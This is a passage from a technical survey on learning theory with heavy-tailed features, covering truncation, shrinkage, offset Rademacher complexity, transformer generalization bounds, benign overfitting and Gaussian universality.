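For well-behaved features, the Forster–Warmuth bound is much larger than the rate σ²d/n. With σ = 0.1, m = 1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the rate is 0.00001 and the bound is 200 times larger. For histogram features, whose constants grow with d, the Forster–Warmuth bound can be the more useful guarantee. With d = 100 and δ = 1%, the fourth-moment theorem for least squares gives no guarantee below 2.2 million points, but the Forster–Warmuth bound already limits the average excess risk to 0.02m² at n = 10,000.

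### The logarithm, computation and other losses

If Σ is known, replacing the average in the projection estimator with a robust mean gives a bound of order m²(d + log(1/δ))/n. The estimator for unknown Σ has an extra factor log(n/d), which is about 7 for n = 10,000 and d = 10. No later work appears to remove this factor without adding a restriction. *Exploring Local Norms in Exp-concave Statistical Learning* (2023) proves a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n for ERM over convex classes, but only for bounded losses. *Local Risk Bounds for Statistical Aggregation* (2023) also avoids logarithms of the sample size and also makes boundedness assumptions.

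Progress on computation has come from online learning, in which an algorithm predicts responses one at a time and updates after each. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor. Averaging the algorithm's predictors turns a regret bound into a bound on the expected excess risk, but for improper algorithms the corresponding high-probability bound can fail, as before. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) points out that a version of the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster has excess risk of constant order with constant probability.

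Van der Hoeven and colleagues correct this by changing the loss that the algorithm works with. They evaluate each competitor f at the midpoint between its prediction and the algorithm's own current prediction. The curvature of the loss then produces a negative term that cancels the random fluctuations, much as midpoints offset the selection errors in the estimator of Mourtada and colleagues. If the regret for the modified loss is at most ρ, the excess risk is at most

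( 2ρ + 2γ log(1/δ) ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where γ depends on the curvature and on the largest possible difference in loss. For linear regression this gives an efficient algorithm with the best rate up to logarithms. However, a limit on the difference in loss requires bounded predictions, so the features and weights must be bounded again.

The Forster–Warmuth estimator still requires the least computation if a bound on the average is enough. Once the pseudoinverse is known, each prediction takes on the order of d² operations. *Forster-Warmuth Counterfactual Regression* (2023) applies the estimator to problems with partly unobserved outcomes, such as the effect of a treatment that a patient did not receive. With J functions of the features as predictors, the leading term in its bound on the root mean square error is √(2m²J/n), the square root of the original bound with J in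 place of d. Further terms account for the approximation error and the bias from estimating the unobserved outcomes.

Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors*, extended guarantees without feature conditions to logistic regression. There the labels are ±1 and the loss is log(1 + exp(−Y⟨w, X⟩)), which is unbounded if X is. If a linear function separates the labels perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the best weights are infinite. For weights of length at most b, earlier online methods that return a single logistic model have a regret that can grow like d·exp(b), and mixtures of such models reduce this to d log(bn). Qian and colleagues construct a mixture whose average excess risk is of order

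d log(n)/n,

with no condition on the features or on the length of the weights.

They first study an online problem in which the learner knows the set of feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ in advance, but not their order, so the prior distribution on the weights can depend on the features. For the squared loss, a suitable prior has a density proportional to exp(−λ Σₜ ⟨w, xₜ⟩²), which depends on the size of a weight vector's predictions rather than its length. If one feature is multiplied by a hundred, the prior shrinks its weight by the same factor and the predictions stay the same. For the logistic loss, they also include predictors that act as linear separators, to cover infinite weights.

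The method also works for the hinge loss. If a linear function separates the labels with margin γ, the total loss over n rounds, measured in units of the margin, is of order d log n and does not depend on γ. The classical perceptron algorithm makes at most on the order of 1/γ² mistakes. With constants set to one, the two bounds are about 92 and 10,000 for γ = 0.01, d = 10 and n = 10,000.

For logistic regression, the general construction takes time exponential in d in the worst case. Under mild additional conditions on the features, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an excess risk of order (d + log n) log(n)/n.

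## Truncating the features themselves (2017 to 2026)

Truncated least squares limits a predictor's output. Another approach limits the inputs by shrinking every feature larger than a threshold M to size M before fitting. The classical theorems apply to the truncated features because they are bounded, but their distribution differs from the original, which introduces bias. Lowering M increases this bias, while raising it weakens the guarantees the theorems give.

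### The choice of threshold

Consider the Pareto variable with tail index 3, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, and suppose we estimate its mean from n = 10,000 draws. Truncation at M lowers the mean by the integral of t⁻³ from M to infinity, which is 1/(2M²). Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance v as well as the range, limits the random error of the truncated average to

√( 2v log(2/δ)/n ) + M log(2/δ)/(3n)

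with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives the values for δ = 1%.

| Threshold M | Expected number of truncated draws | Bias | Limit on random error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 0.125 | 0.029 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| 18 | 1.7 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | below 0.000001 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

The best threshold changes about two draws in 10,000. For the untruncated average, Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.087.

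If the proof uses only the range, McDiarmid's inequality limits the random error to M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), which is proportional to M. The best threshold is then much lower, about 4, and the sum is 0.096. For a general power tail with index β > 1, the bias is of order M^(1−β). Balancing this bias against M/√n gives the rate n^(−(β−1)/(2β)), or n^(−1/3) for β = 3.

### Thresholds above the largest likely value

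A cautious choice is a threshold M that all n draws stay below with probability 1 − δ, so that truncation almost never changes the sample. This threshold is of order √log(n/δ) for sub-Gaussian features and (n/δ)^(1/β) for power tails. In a theorem whose error is proportional to M/√n, sub-Gaussian features increase the error only by a factor of order √log(n/δ). Power tails slow the rate to n^(−(1/2−1/β)), which is n^(−1/6) for β = 3, and for β ≤ 2 the bound does not shrink as n grows.

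Attia and Koren (2024), in *A Note on High-Probability Analysis of Algorithms*, make the light-tailed case into a general reduction. They consider any algorithm that makes n random draws, where each draw Z satisfies

P( ‖Z − E Z‖ ≥ t ) ≤ c exp( −(t/s)^γ ).

These are the weak-exponential tails defined earlier, with γ = 2 for sub-Gaussian noise. They show that one can replace the draws with bounded ones that have the same means and never deviate from them by more than

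4s ( max( log(2cn/δ), 2/γ ) )^(1/γ).

The algorithm's output does not change with probability at least 1 − δ. Any theorem about the algorithm with bounded noise therefore also holds for the light-tailed noise, with this value as the bound and δ added to the failure probability.

To construct the bounded draw, they centre Z at zero and choose a level r that its length exceeds with probability at most δ/(2n). They redraw Z until its length is at most r. This shifts the mean slightly, so with probability δ/(2n) they replace the result with a fixed vector that points opposite to the shift. The shift is small enough that a vector shorter than 4r cancels it.

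The loss is only logarithmic, but it is numerically noticeable. For standard normal noise, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the bound on each draw is 22. With such a bound, Azuma's inequality, a relative of McDiarmid's for sums of successive draws, limits the average of 10,000 normal draws to 0.73 with 99% probability, while the normal tail bound gives 0.030. Attia and Koren prove that no general reduction can do better, apart from constants, because an algorithm might return the maximum of its n draws.

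Their main application is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights in small steps using noisy gradient estimates. The reduction suits this problem because the proof only requires each estimate to have the correct mean. A correct mean is not enough for features, because a predictor's expected loss depends on the whole distribution of X. A proof that replaces the features must therefore also bound the resulting change in risk.

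The same construction works for power tails with β > 1, where r and the correcting vector are both of order (n/δ)^(1/β). The reduction then worsens the guarantee by a factor that is a power of n, as before.

### Shrinkage by the fourth-power norm

Zhu (2017), in *Taming the heavy-tailed features by shrinkage and clipping*, uses a lower threshold, which changes some of the data. With ‖x‖₄ = (Σⱼ xⱼ⁴)^(1/4), the shrunk feature vector is

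X̃ = min( 1, M/‖X‖₄ ) X.

Shrinkage reduces the size of X but keeps its direction. The method comes from earlier work on covariance matrices, published as *A shrinkage principle for heavy-tailed data* (2021). In it, Fan, Wang and Zhu found that the sample covariance matrix is not optimal in high dimensions, but that one computed from shrunk data can be.

The main step is to show that the average of X̃X̃ᵀ is close to E XXᵀ. Suppose E⟨u, X⟩⁴ ≤ R for every u of length 1. Shrinkage affects only vectors with ‖X‖₄ > M, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

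E⟨u, X⟩² − E⟨u, X̃⟩² ≤ √( R · P(‖X‖₄ > M) ) ≤ R√d/M².

The last step is Markov's inequality, since the mean of ‖X‖₄⁴ is at most Rd. The bias is thus of order √d/M².

For the random error, Zhu uses a version of Bernstein's inequality for matrices. The squared length of X̃ is at most √d M², and this takes the place of the range. The variance term is at most R(d + 1), whatever the threshold. With failure probability a power of 1/n, the random error is then of order

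√( R d log n/n ) + √d M² log n/n.

Choosing M = (nR/log n)^(1/4) makes the bias and both parts of the random error of order √(R d log n/n). By Markov's inequality, this threshold shrinks at most a fraction d log n/n of the vectors on average, which is 0.9% for d = 10 and n = 10,000. For ten standard normal features with the same n, M is 7.5 and ‖X‖₄ is typically a little above 2, so hardly any vectors are shrunk.

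The fourth-power norm ‖X‖₄ is convenient because its threshold does not contain d, but it is not essential. By the same argument, shrinking by the Euclidean norm gives the same order of error at the threshold (dnR/log n)^(1/4).

Zhu applies shrinkage to generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, and chooses the weights that make the observed responses most probable. The responses may contain additional errors that are nearly uncorrelated with the features, and Zhu truncates them as well. Features and responses need finite fourth moments, and the conditional variance of an uncorrupted response must have a fixed limit. With both thresholds of order (n/log n)^(1/4), the estimated weights w̃ satisfy, for every ξ > 1,

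P( ‖w̃ − w‖ ≥ C ξ √(d log n/n) ) ≤ 3 n^(1−ξ).

For n = 10,000, ξ has to be 1.6 for a failure probability of 1% and 2.6 for one in a million, so the error bound rises by about 60%. The bound for ordinary least squares with heavy-tailed noise grows like 1/√δ, so it rises by a factor of 100 over the same change. The disadvantages of the first bound are the factor √log n, about 3 here, and the constant C.

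When the number of features d is much larger than the number of data points n, but only s features have non-zero weights, Zhu truncates each feature separately at order (n/log d)^(1/4) and adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The error is then of order √(s log d/n), the same as for sub-Gaussian features.

Truncation can also introduce an error that the rate does not show. If Y = ⟨w, X⟩ exactly, ordinary least squares recovers w, but truncating X and Y separately moves points off the line. Suppose a single feature has a random sign and a size with P(|X| > t) = t⁻⁵, and Y = 2X. With n = 10,000 and both thresholds at (n/log n)^(1/4) = 5.7, every point with |X| above 2.9 leaves the line. Even with unlimited data, least squares at these thresholds would give a weight of 1.982 instead of 2. This error of 0.018 exceeds the typical error of about 0.008 for ordinary least squares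 with noise of variance 1. Higher thresholds would reduce the error, but a user who does not know the tails cannot choose them from the theorem. Zhu's simulations set the thresholds by cross-validation, which compares candidate values on held-out data.

### Simulations and mislabelled digits

Zhu simulates linear regression with 1,000 features, five with weight 1 and the rest with weight 0, and up to 10,000 data points. The noise has standard deviation 5 and is either normal or t-distributed with 2.1 or 4.1 degrees of freedom. Truncation helps more when the noise has heavier tails. It helps much more when the features are also heavy-tailed (4.1 degrees of freedom) than when they are normal.

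A second set of simulations uses logistic regression with wrong labels. Each label, 0 or 1, flips with a known probability p below one half. A correction by Natarajan and colleagues reweights the loss so that its mean over the random flips equals the loss with the true label. In logistic regression, this means replacing the observed label z by (z − p)/(1 − 2p). With p = 40%, the labels 0 and 1 become −2 and 3. The correction removes the bias but magnifies the effect of each wrong label. That effect is also proportional to the size of the feature vector, so shrinking large feature vectors limits it.

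With ten features and p = 10%, shrinkage clearly reduces the error in the weights for t-distributed features and makes no difference for normal ones. The improvement extends to 2.1 degrees of freedom, where the fourth moment is infinite and the theorem does not apply. With 100 features, of which three matter, truncating each feature separately helps even for normal features. Zhu found this surprising and suspects that truncation makes the penalty on the weights more effective.

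Zhu also tested shrinkage on MNIST images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9. The features came from inside a neural network that already recognised all ten digits with 0.8% error. Zhu flipped labels at random, fitted a corrected logistic regression to these features with and without shrinkage at M = 0.7, and averaged the test error over 100 repetitions.

| Test error | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
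|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shrinkage | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| With shrinkage | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Shrinkage makes the classifier slightly worse when the labels are correct and helps only when some are wrong. It also limits the influence of mislabelled points when the features are bounded, so the experiment does not establish that the network's features are heavy-tailed. The test was also mild. The network was already trained, so the wrong labels affected only the final classifier, and the correction used the true value of p.

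In *Taming heavy-tailed features by shrinkage*, a later version of the work, Zhu and Zhou (2021) moved the operation inside a convolutional network for handwritten digits, adding a layer that shrinks its input by the fourth-power norm. With mislabelled and noisy images, the added layer reduced the error rate by more than 30% in relative terms. Both tests use a data set that is small and easy by current standards, and do not show whether such a layer would help a large modern network.

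### Offset Rademacher complexity

Shrinkage gives the weights an error of order √(d log n/n), hence a squared error close to d/n. For classes beyond linear predictors, proofs of such rates often use local Rademacher complexity. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, replaced its fixed points with a penalty. The offset Rademacher complexity of a class H is

E sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ [ εᵢ h(Xᵢ) − c h(Xᵢ)² ], for a constant c > 0.

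A large function may correlate well with the random signs, but its squared size then counts against it. For the class of all linear functions, the supremum has a closed form. Its average over the signs is 1/(4cn) times the sum of the leverages of the sample points. Leverages sum to d if the sample vectors span the space, so the complexity is

d/(4cn)

for features of any size and weights of any length. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and c = 1, this is 0.00025. The ordinary Rademacher complexity of the same class is infinite because the weights have no limit.

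For least squares over a convex class, the penalty comes from a geometric fact. Let h = f̂ − f*. On the sample, the average squared error of f* exceeds that of f̂ by at least the average of h². Adding this difference to the excess risk gives

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ (sampling error of the multiplier term) + E h² − (2/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)².

Liang and colleagues assume a lower isometry bound, meaning that the sample average of h² is at least three quarters of its mean for every h. The last two terms then sum to at most −2/3 times that sample average, and this negative remainder is the penalty. The high-probability theorem also assumes finite fourth moments of the noise and of the differences between predictors, but neither has to be bounded.

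The first version of the paper assumed only the small-ball condition, which Mendelson pointed out was too weak. That condition guarantees only some fixed fraction of E h², such as the 0.077 found earlier for a single predictor with normal features, and doubling this is not enough to cancel E h². For ten standard normal features and δ = 1%, Oliveira's eigenvalue bound guarantees the required three quarters of E h² once n reaches about 48,000.

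In the high-probability theorem, each random sign is also multiplied by the noise ξᵢ of its data point. For linear predictors, the average over the signs becomes Σᵢ ξᵢ² hᵢ/(4cn), where hᵢ is the leverage of point i. If the noise is independent of the features, this quantity has mean σ²d/(4cn). It can be far larger if noise and leverage are large at the same points, which is also why constrained least squares lost a factor of √d on bounded data.

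The geometric fact fails for non-convex classes. For these, Liang and colleagues analyse Audibert's two-step estimator, which runs ERM once, then again over all mixtures of the first result with members of the class. Its output satisfies a similar inequality, with the average of h² multiplied by 1/18.

### Bounds for Transformers

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* applies offset complexity to neural networks with attention. The input X is a matrix with T rows of d numbers, one row per token (a word or part of a word). An attention layer replaces each row with a weighted average of all rows, with weights that depend on X, and multiplies the result by learned matrices. A final weight vector turns one row into a prediction.

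The analysis works with the excess loss at an input X, meaning the difference in loss between f and f*, averaged over the response. If the excess loss lies between 0 and b, its square is at most b times its value, which provides the penalty. For bounded inputs, the average excess risk of ERM is at most of order

(b/n)(1 + log N) + a,

plus a term for how well the class can approximate the target. Here N is the covering number, the number of networks needed to match every network in the class to within a on the sample. In a network with a single layer, b is proportional to the largest possible input. In the multi-layer networks of the paper, a normalisation step fixes the size of the final rows, and b does not depend on the inputs.

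The lower limit of 0 holds if f* is the best predictor of any kind, but if f* is only the best network in its class, another network can do better at some inputs. The excess loss is negative at those inputs, and the proof does not cover this case.

For unbounded inputs, the paper shrinks X to length M whenever its length exceeds M, where the length is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the length has a sub-Gaussian tail, the truncation error falls like exp(−M²/(2ν²)) for a scale constant ν. A threshold of order √log n makes it negligible, and the paper gives a rate of about

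√(log n)/n.

This rate is plausible, but the printed proof does not establish it. The sub-Gaussian theorems limit the norms of the weight matrices, and the covering lemma for this case shows that log N is at most a constant divided by a². The theorems use the logarithm of that bound where they should use the bound itself. Once this extra logarithm is removed, the best choice of a gives only about n^(−1/3). The paper's other covering bound, for weight matrices of limited rank, grows only logarithmically in 1/a, so in that case the sub-Gaussian rate holds up to one more factor of log n.

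The factor √log n also does not show the size of the inputs. A text of 1,000 tokens, each represented by 1,000 standard normal numbers, has a Euclidean norm of about 1,000. M must be at least this large, and the single-layer bound is proportional to M.

For heavy tails, the paper assumes that the length exceeds t with probability at most C t^(−β) for some β > 2. It also replaces the loss by a robust version that grows slowly for large errors. The truncation error is of order M^(2−β), and the paper states a rate of about

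n^(−(β−2)/(β−1)).

Balancing M^(2−β) against M/n does give this rate, but it requires M = n^(1/(β−1)), whereas the paper recommends M = n^(1/(β−2)). The recommended threshold would be right if M entered the complexity term only through a logarithm, as the accompanying remark states, but the rate would then be close to 1/n. The remark combines the threshold for one case with the rate for the other. In a single-layer network, where M multiplies the bound, the recommended threshold gives no guarantee for β ≤ 3.

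The final inequality in the appendix also has a term of order M^(1−β/2) that appears in neither the theorems nor the preceding integrals. The heavy-tail theorems cite an assumption that the inputs are bounded with probability 1, so taken literally, they cover only bounded inputs. The authors probably meant to use only the part of the assumption about the rank of the weight matrices.

### Whether the slow rate is necessary

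At β = 3 the stated rate is n^(−1/2), while least squares with a single Pareto feature of the same index has an excess risk of at most 3σ²/n. Part of the gap arises because the proof bounds the truncation error by multiplying the change in the input, which can be as large as ‖X‖, by a sensitivity of the network that also grows like ‖X‖. But the paper shows elsewhere that the prediction of a single-layer network is at most a constant times ‖X‖. Truncation therefore changes the prediction by at most a constant times ‖X‖, and for a Lipschitz loss the truncation error is only of order M^(1−β). Balancing this against M/n gives M = n^(1/β) and the rate n^(−(β−1)/β), if the rest of the proof is sound. The table compares the results for a single layer, ignoring logarithms.

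| Tail index β | Stated rate | Bound at the recommended threshold | Rate with the smaller truncation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | n^(−1/3) | grows like n | n^(−3/5) |
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | does not shrink | n^(−2/3) |
| 4 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−3/4) |

In the multi-layer network, normalisation bounds every prediction. Truncation can then change the loss by at most a constant, and only when the input exceeds M, which happens with probability of order M^(−β). With M = n^(1/β), the truncation error is of order 1/n, and the complexity term depends on the input size only logarithmically. The same argument therefore gives a rate close to 1/n for every β > 0.

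Without normalisation, the rate n^(−(β−1)/β) is the best that a tail condition alone can guarantee. The earlier example of a response with an unknown sign shows this when the single feature X equals n^(1/β) with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The response is either X or −X, and the tail condition holds with C = 1. A sample of zeros doesn't reveal the sign, so for one of the two signs the absolute loss at the large value is at least n^(1/β). That value has probability 1/n, so the excess risk is at least n^(1/β)/n = n^(−(β−1)/β). A network with one token and no non-linearity can represent both responses, so the example applies to attention layers too.

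The stated rate is slower than this for every β, so it comes from the method of proof. The rate for least squares is faster than the limit because its theorems also assume the small-ball condition or norm equivalence, which exclude such rare directions.

### Truncating projections instead of vectors

The single-layer bound is proportional to M because its proof uses the range of the excess loss in place of the variance. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, keep the two apart. They estimate the mean μ of a random vector when someone may have altered a small share of the sample. In their proof, they leave the vectors alone and truncate their projections on every direction u. With clip(t) for the value of t after truncation at −M and M, the truncated Rademacher complexity is

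E sup over u of | (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ clip( ⟨u, Xᵢ − μ⟩ ) |.

Truncation never increases the distance between two numbers, so contraction applies with slope 1. The truncated complexity is therefore at most a constant times the mean length of X̄ − μ, where X̄ is the sample average. This mean length is at most √(E‖X − μ‖²/n), which does not depend on M. For squared projections, which appear in covariance matrices and in the quadratic term of least squares, the slope is 2M and the complexity bound gains a factor of M.

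Talagrand's inequality then limits the largest difference, over all directions, between the average of the truncated projections and its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

9.4 E‖X̄ − μ‖ + 1.9 ν √( log(1/δ)/n ) + 2.7 M log(1/δ)/n,

where ν is the largest standard deviation in any direction. As in the Pareto example at the start of this section, M multiplies only the term of order 1/n. If the p-th moments of the projections are at most ν_p^p, the bias is at most ν_p^p/M^(p−1).

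A further lemma connects truncation to something that an algorithm can do without knowing μ. If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−s) no direction has more than s projections above M in size. The large projections may belong to different data points in different directions, but there are few of them in each. Truncating projections therefore has nearly the same effect as giving zero weight to a small number of points, and the algorithms of Oliveira and colleagues search for suitable weights. With known covariance, the error is of order

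√( E‖X − μ‖²/n ) + ν √( log(1/δ)/n ) + ν_p q^(1−1/p),

where q is the altered share of the sample plus log(1/δ)/n. The algorithms need to know neither p nor ν_p. If the covariance is unknown, the error generally has an additional term of order ν√q.

The order of this error is optimal, but the constants are not practical. For 100 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1%, the lemma requires M to be about 140,000, although a typical vector has length 10. The term containing M is then in the hundreds, while Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the average of the unaltered data by 3.2.

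## When the dimension grows with the sample (2019 to 2026)

Most of the bounds so far need many data points per feature. For least squares, the rate σ²d/n equals the noise variance σ² when d reaches n, and the eigenvalue bounds behind this rate need n to be a large multiple of d. The exact minimax risk for normal features, σ²d/(n − d − 1), grows without limit as d approaches n. With n = 1,000, it reaches 9.1σ² at d = 900. When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly.

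A bound can be useful even when d is very large, because the Rademacher complexity of linear predictors depends on E‖X‖², which can still be small. *Dimension-free uniform concentration bound for logistic regression* (Nakakita, 2024) expresses this dependence through the effective rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of E XXᵀ divided by the largest one. When the weights and features are bounded in norm, the average loss converges to the risk for all predictors, by the classical argument, if the effective rank times log n is small compared with n. Nakakita removes the logarithm and the bound on the features, but assumes that smooth functions of the rescaled features concentrate as they do for normal data. Neither result helps when the effective rank is close to n.

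A model that fits noisy data exactly has zero average loss but a risk of at least σ², so any valid bound on the gap between them is at least σ². The bound can show that the excess risk is small only if it is almost exactly σ², so its constants cannot be loose. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that a broad family of bounds computed from the fitted model must be too large by a constant for some simple distributions.

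Researchers have therefore asked instead when a model that fits its data exactly still predicts well, and what value the error approaches when n and d grow together at a fixed ratio k = n/d. For least squares with normal features and k > 1, the exact risk formula gives a limit of σ²/(k − 1).

### Benign overfitting

When d exceeds n, a common choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits every data point. Gradient descent on the squared loss converges to it when started from zero. If its excess risk is small despite noisy responses, the overfitting is called benign.

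For example, suppose there are n = 1,000 points with one strong feature, of variance 1 and true weight w, and a million weak features, each of variance 0.0001 and true weight zero. All features are independent and normal. The weak part of each feature vector has squared length of about 100, and the weak parts of different points are nearly orthogonal. The weak features can fit whatever the strong feature leaves unexplained, using weights whose squared length is about 1/100 of the sum of squared residuals. Minimising the total length of the weight vector is then nearly the same as ridge regression on the strong feature with penalty 100.

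The strong weight is estimated at about 1,000/1,100 of its true value, which adds 0.008w² to the risk, and its sampling error adds 0.0008σ². The weak weights fit the noise and have a total squared length of about 10σ², but they add only 0.001σ² to the risk because their features have such small variance. The model fits 1,000 noisy responses exactly, yet its excess risk is only about 0.002σ² + 0.008w².

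Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of E XXᵀ and define

r_j = Σ_{i>j} λᵢ / λ_{j+1} and R_j = (Σ_{i>j} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>j} λᵢ².

Both roughly count the directions that share the variance left over after the j strongest, and r₀ is the effective rank. Let j* be the smallest j for which r_j is at least a constant times n. If j* is below a constant fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most a constant times

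‖w*‖² λ₁ max( √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n) ) + σ² log(1/δ) ( j*/n + n/R_{j*} ),

where w* is the best weight vector and σ is a sub-Gaussian constant of the noise. In the example j* = 1 and R₁ is one million, so the bracket in the second term is 0.002, as calculated directly. A matching lower bound shows that this part is of the right order. The first term is much too large here, about 0.32w². A later bound by Tsigler and Bartlett, which Lecué and Shang (2022) restate in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, gives about 0.01w² with constants set to one.

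Benign overfitting thus requires far more weak directions than data points. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, few eigenvalue sequences allow it. For example, eigenvalues proportional to j^(−p) (log(j + 1))^(−q) allow it only if p = 1 and q > 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n. Adding a little independent noise of equal variance to every feature is then enough, even if the original eigenvalues fall exponentially.

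### Where the tails enter

The theorem assumes that X, after rotation and rescaling, has independent sub-Gaussian components. The proof uses this to control the n × n matrix of inner products between the weak parts of the feature vectors. In the example, this matrix is close to 100 times the identity. Its largest and smallest eigenvalues must be within a constant factor of each other. Each diagonal entry is a weighted sum of squared sub-Gaussian variables, so a sub-exponential inequality shows that it is close to its mean. A lower bound on the eigenvalues was enough for least squares with d well below n, but this proof also needs an upper bound, which can fail when the features have heavy tails.

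The damage may be modest. Suppose the weak features in the example have the same variance as before, but with Pareto tails of index 3 and a random sign. The largest of the billion weak values in the sample is then typically about 6, and its square raises one diagonal entry from 100 to about 130.

Lecué and Shang prove the same rate as for normal data when the projections of X have about log n well-behaved moments and the noise has slightly more than four moments. This allows tails heavier than any exponential. But log n grows with the sample size, so features with a fixed tail index eventually violate the condition. For index 5, this happens when n reaches about 150. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) also treats a case with weak moment assumptions, for other norms of the weights.

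For classification, Okudo and Kobayashi (2024), in *Benign Overfitting under Learning Rate Conditions for α Sub-exponential Inputs*, allow the weak-exponential tails defined earlier, of order exp(−t^α) with α between 0 and 2. Their motivation was the tails they measured in small image-recognition networks. The two classes have centres μ and −μ, the coordinates around each centre are independent up to a rotation, and a share η of the labels may be wrong. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the training labels, including the wrong ones, by the widest possible gap. Its error on new data is at most

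η + exp( −c ( ‖μ‖²/√d )^α ).

If ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4), the second term vanishes for every α, but more slowly for heavier tails. With ‖μ‖²/√d = 63 and c = 1, the exponent is about 4,000 when α = 2 and about 8 when α = 1/2.

The theorem also requires d to be at least a constant times n²(log(n/δ))^(2/α). With the constant set to one, n = 200 and δ = 1%, this is about 400,000 for α = 2 and 385 million for α = 1/2. The paper's simulations suggest that a much smaller d is enough. With 200 training points, at most 1,500 features and 5% wrong labels, the test error levelled off near 5% even for α = 1/4.

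Okudo and Kobayashi also derive an upper bound on the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent. If n stays fixed, a rate of order 1/d is small enough for every α. If n grows as well, their sufficient rate becomes d^(−2/α), which is smaller for heavier tails. They do not show that larger steps would fail.

Light tails do not guarantee benign overfitting when the interpolator minimises a norm other than the Euclidean norm. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove benign overfitting for many such norms when the features are independent and sub-Gaussian. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute weights, is the exception. For normal features, its minimiser has an excess risk of order σ²/log(d/n) in suitable settings. If the features are random signs, all but one of them scaled down, and d exceeds 2n·2ⁿ, the excess risk is at least σ² log(n)/9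 with probability at least 1/5, for a suitable noise distribution.

With so many random signs, every pattern of signs very likely appears among the weak features. The size of the weak weights needed to fit the residuals then depends only on the largest residual, so the interpolator's strong weight is one that keeps that residual small. With normal features, the interpolator minimises the sum of squared residuals instead. For n = 1,000 the lower bound is 0.77σ², but d would have to exceed 10³⁰⁴, so the example is a warning about general theorems more than about practice.

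### Gaussian universality

For many learning problems with normal features, statisticians can calculate the exact limiting error at a fixed ratio k. Gaussian universality means that other features with the same mean and covariance give the same limit. Montanari and Saeed proved a general version in 2022 that covers features with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, so random signs and normal variables lead to the same limiting error.

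*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) describes two ingredients of proofs of Gaussian universality. By the law of large numbers, quantities such as ‖X‖²/d are close to their means. By the central limit theorem, a prediction ⟨ŵ, X⟩ is nearly normal because it is a sum of many small terms.

The second ingredient fails if the prediction depends mainly on a few features. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) split the fitted weights into their average over possible samples and a random fluctuation. The fluctuation adds a nearly normal term to the prediction at a new point, but the term from the average weights need not be normal, because those weights can point in a direction where X is far from normal.

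With the squared loss, the error can be the same as for normal features even when the predictions are not normal. Yaakoubi and colleagues simulated 50 samples of 30 independent features whose distribution has two peaks. The error matched the one predicted for normal features with the same mean and covariance under the squared loss, but not under a mix of squared and absolute loss. Their theory relies on a heuristic extension of a theorem for normal features.

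### One random scale per sample

The law of large numbers fails if some feature vectors are much longer than others. Suppose a random half of the samples have all features equal to zero, and the other half have independent normal features with variance 2. The features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, as in the standard normal case, and none has a heavy tail. But only n/2 samples carry information, so the excess risk of least squares tends to σ²/(k − 2) instead of σ²/(k − 1), which is twice as large at k = 3.

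A simple elliptical model is X = sZ, where Z is a normal vector and s is a random scale drawn once for each sample. If s has a power-law tail, so does every feature. In *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023) analysed the classification of two such clusters. They found that the error depends on higher moments of s even when the mean and covariance match those of normal clusters. The best ridge penalty is infinite for two normal clusters of equal size, but finite for their heavy-tailed clusters.

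For regression, Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, calculated how fast the weights improve as k grows. If the scale has tail index β and the noise has finite variance, the mean squared error per weight falls like

- 1/k for β > 2,
- 1/(k log k) for β = 2,
- k^(−2/β) for β < 2.

For β > 2, the leading term of ridge regression's squared error is σ²/(k E s²), so for large k the tail no longer matters and universality returns. For β < 2, the weights converge faster when the tails are heavier, because the noise does not grow with the features and a sample with a large scale therefore determines the weights more precisely. Among n = kd samples, the d-th largest scale is of order k^(1/β). The d samples with the largest scales therefore determine the d weights with an error of order σ/k^(1/β), and squaring this gives the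 rate σ²/k^(2/β).

They also used real features, the daily returns of 858 New York stocks over 2,519 days, and simulated the responses from a linear model with normal noise. The returns had a tail index of about 3.3. The theory for normal features predicted the error of ridge regression poorly, but an elliptical model with a matching power-law tail came much closer.
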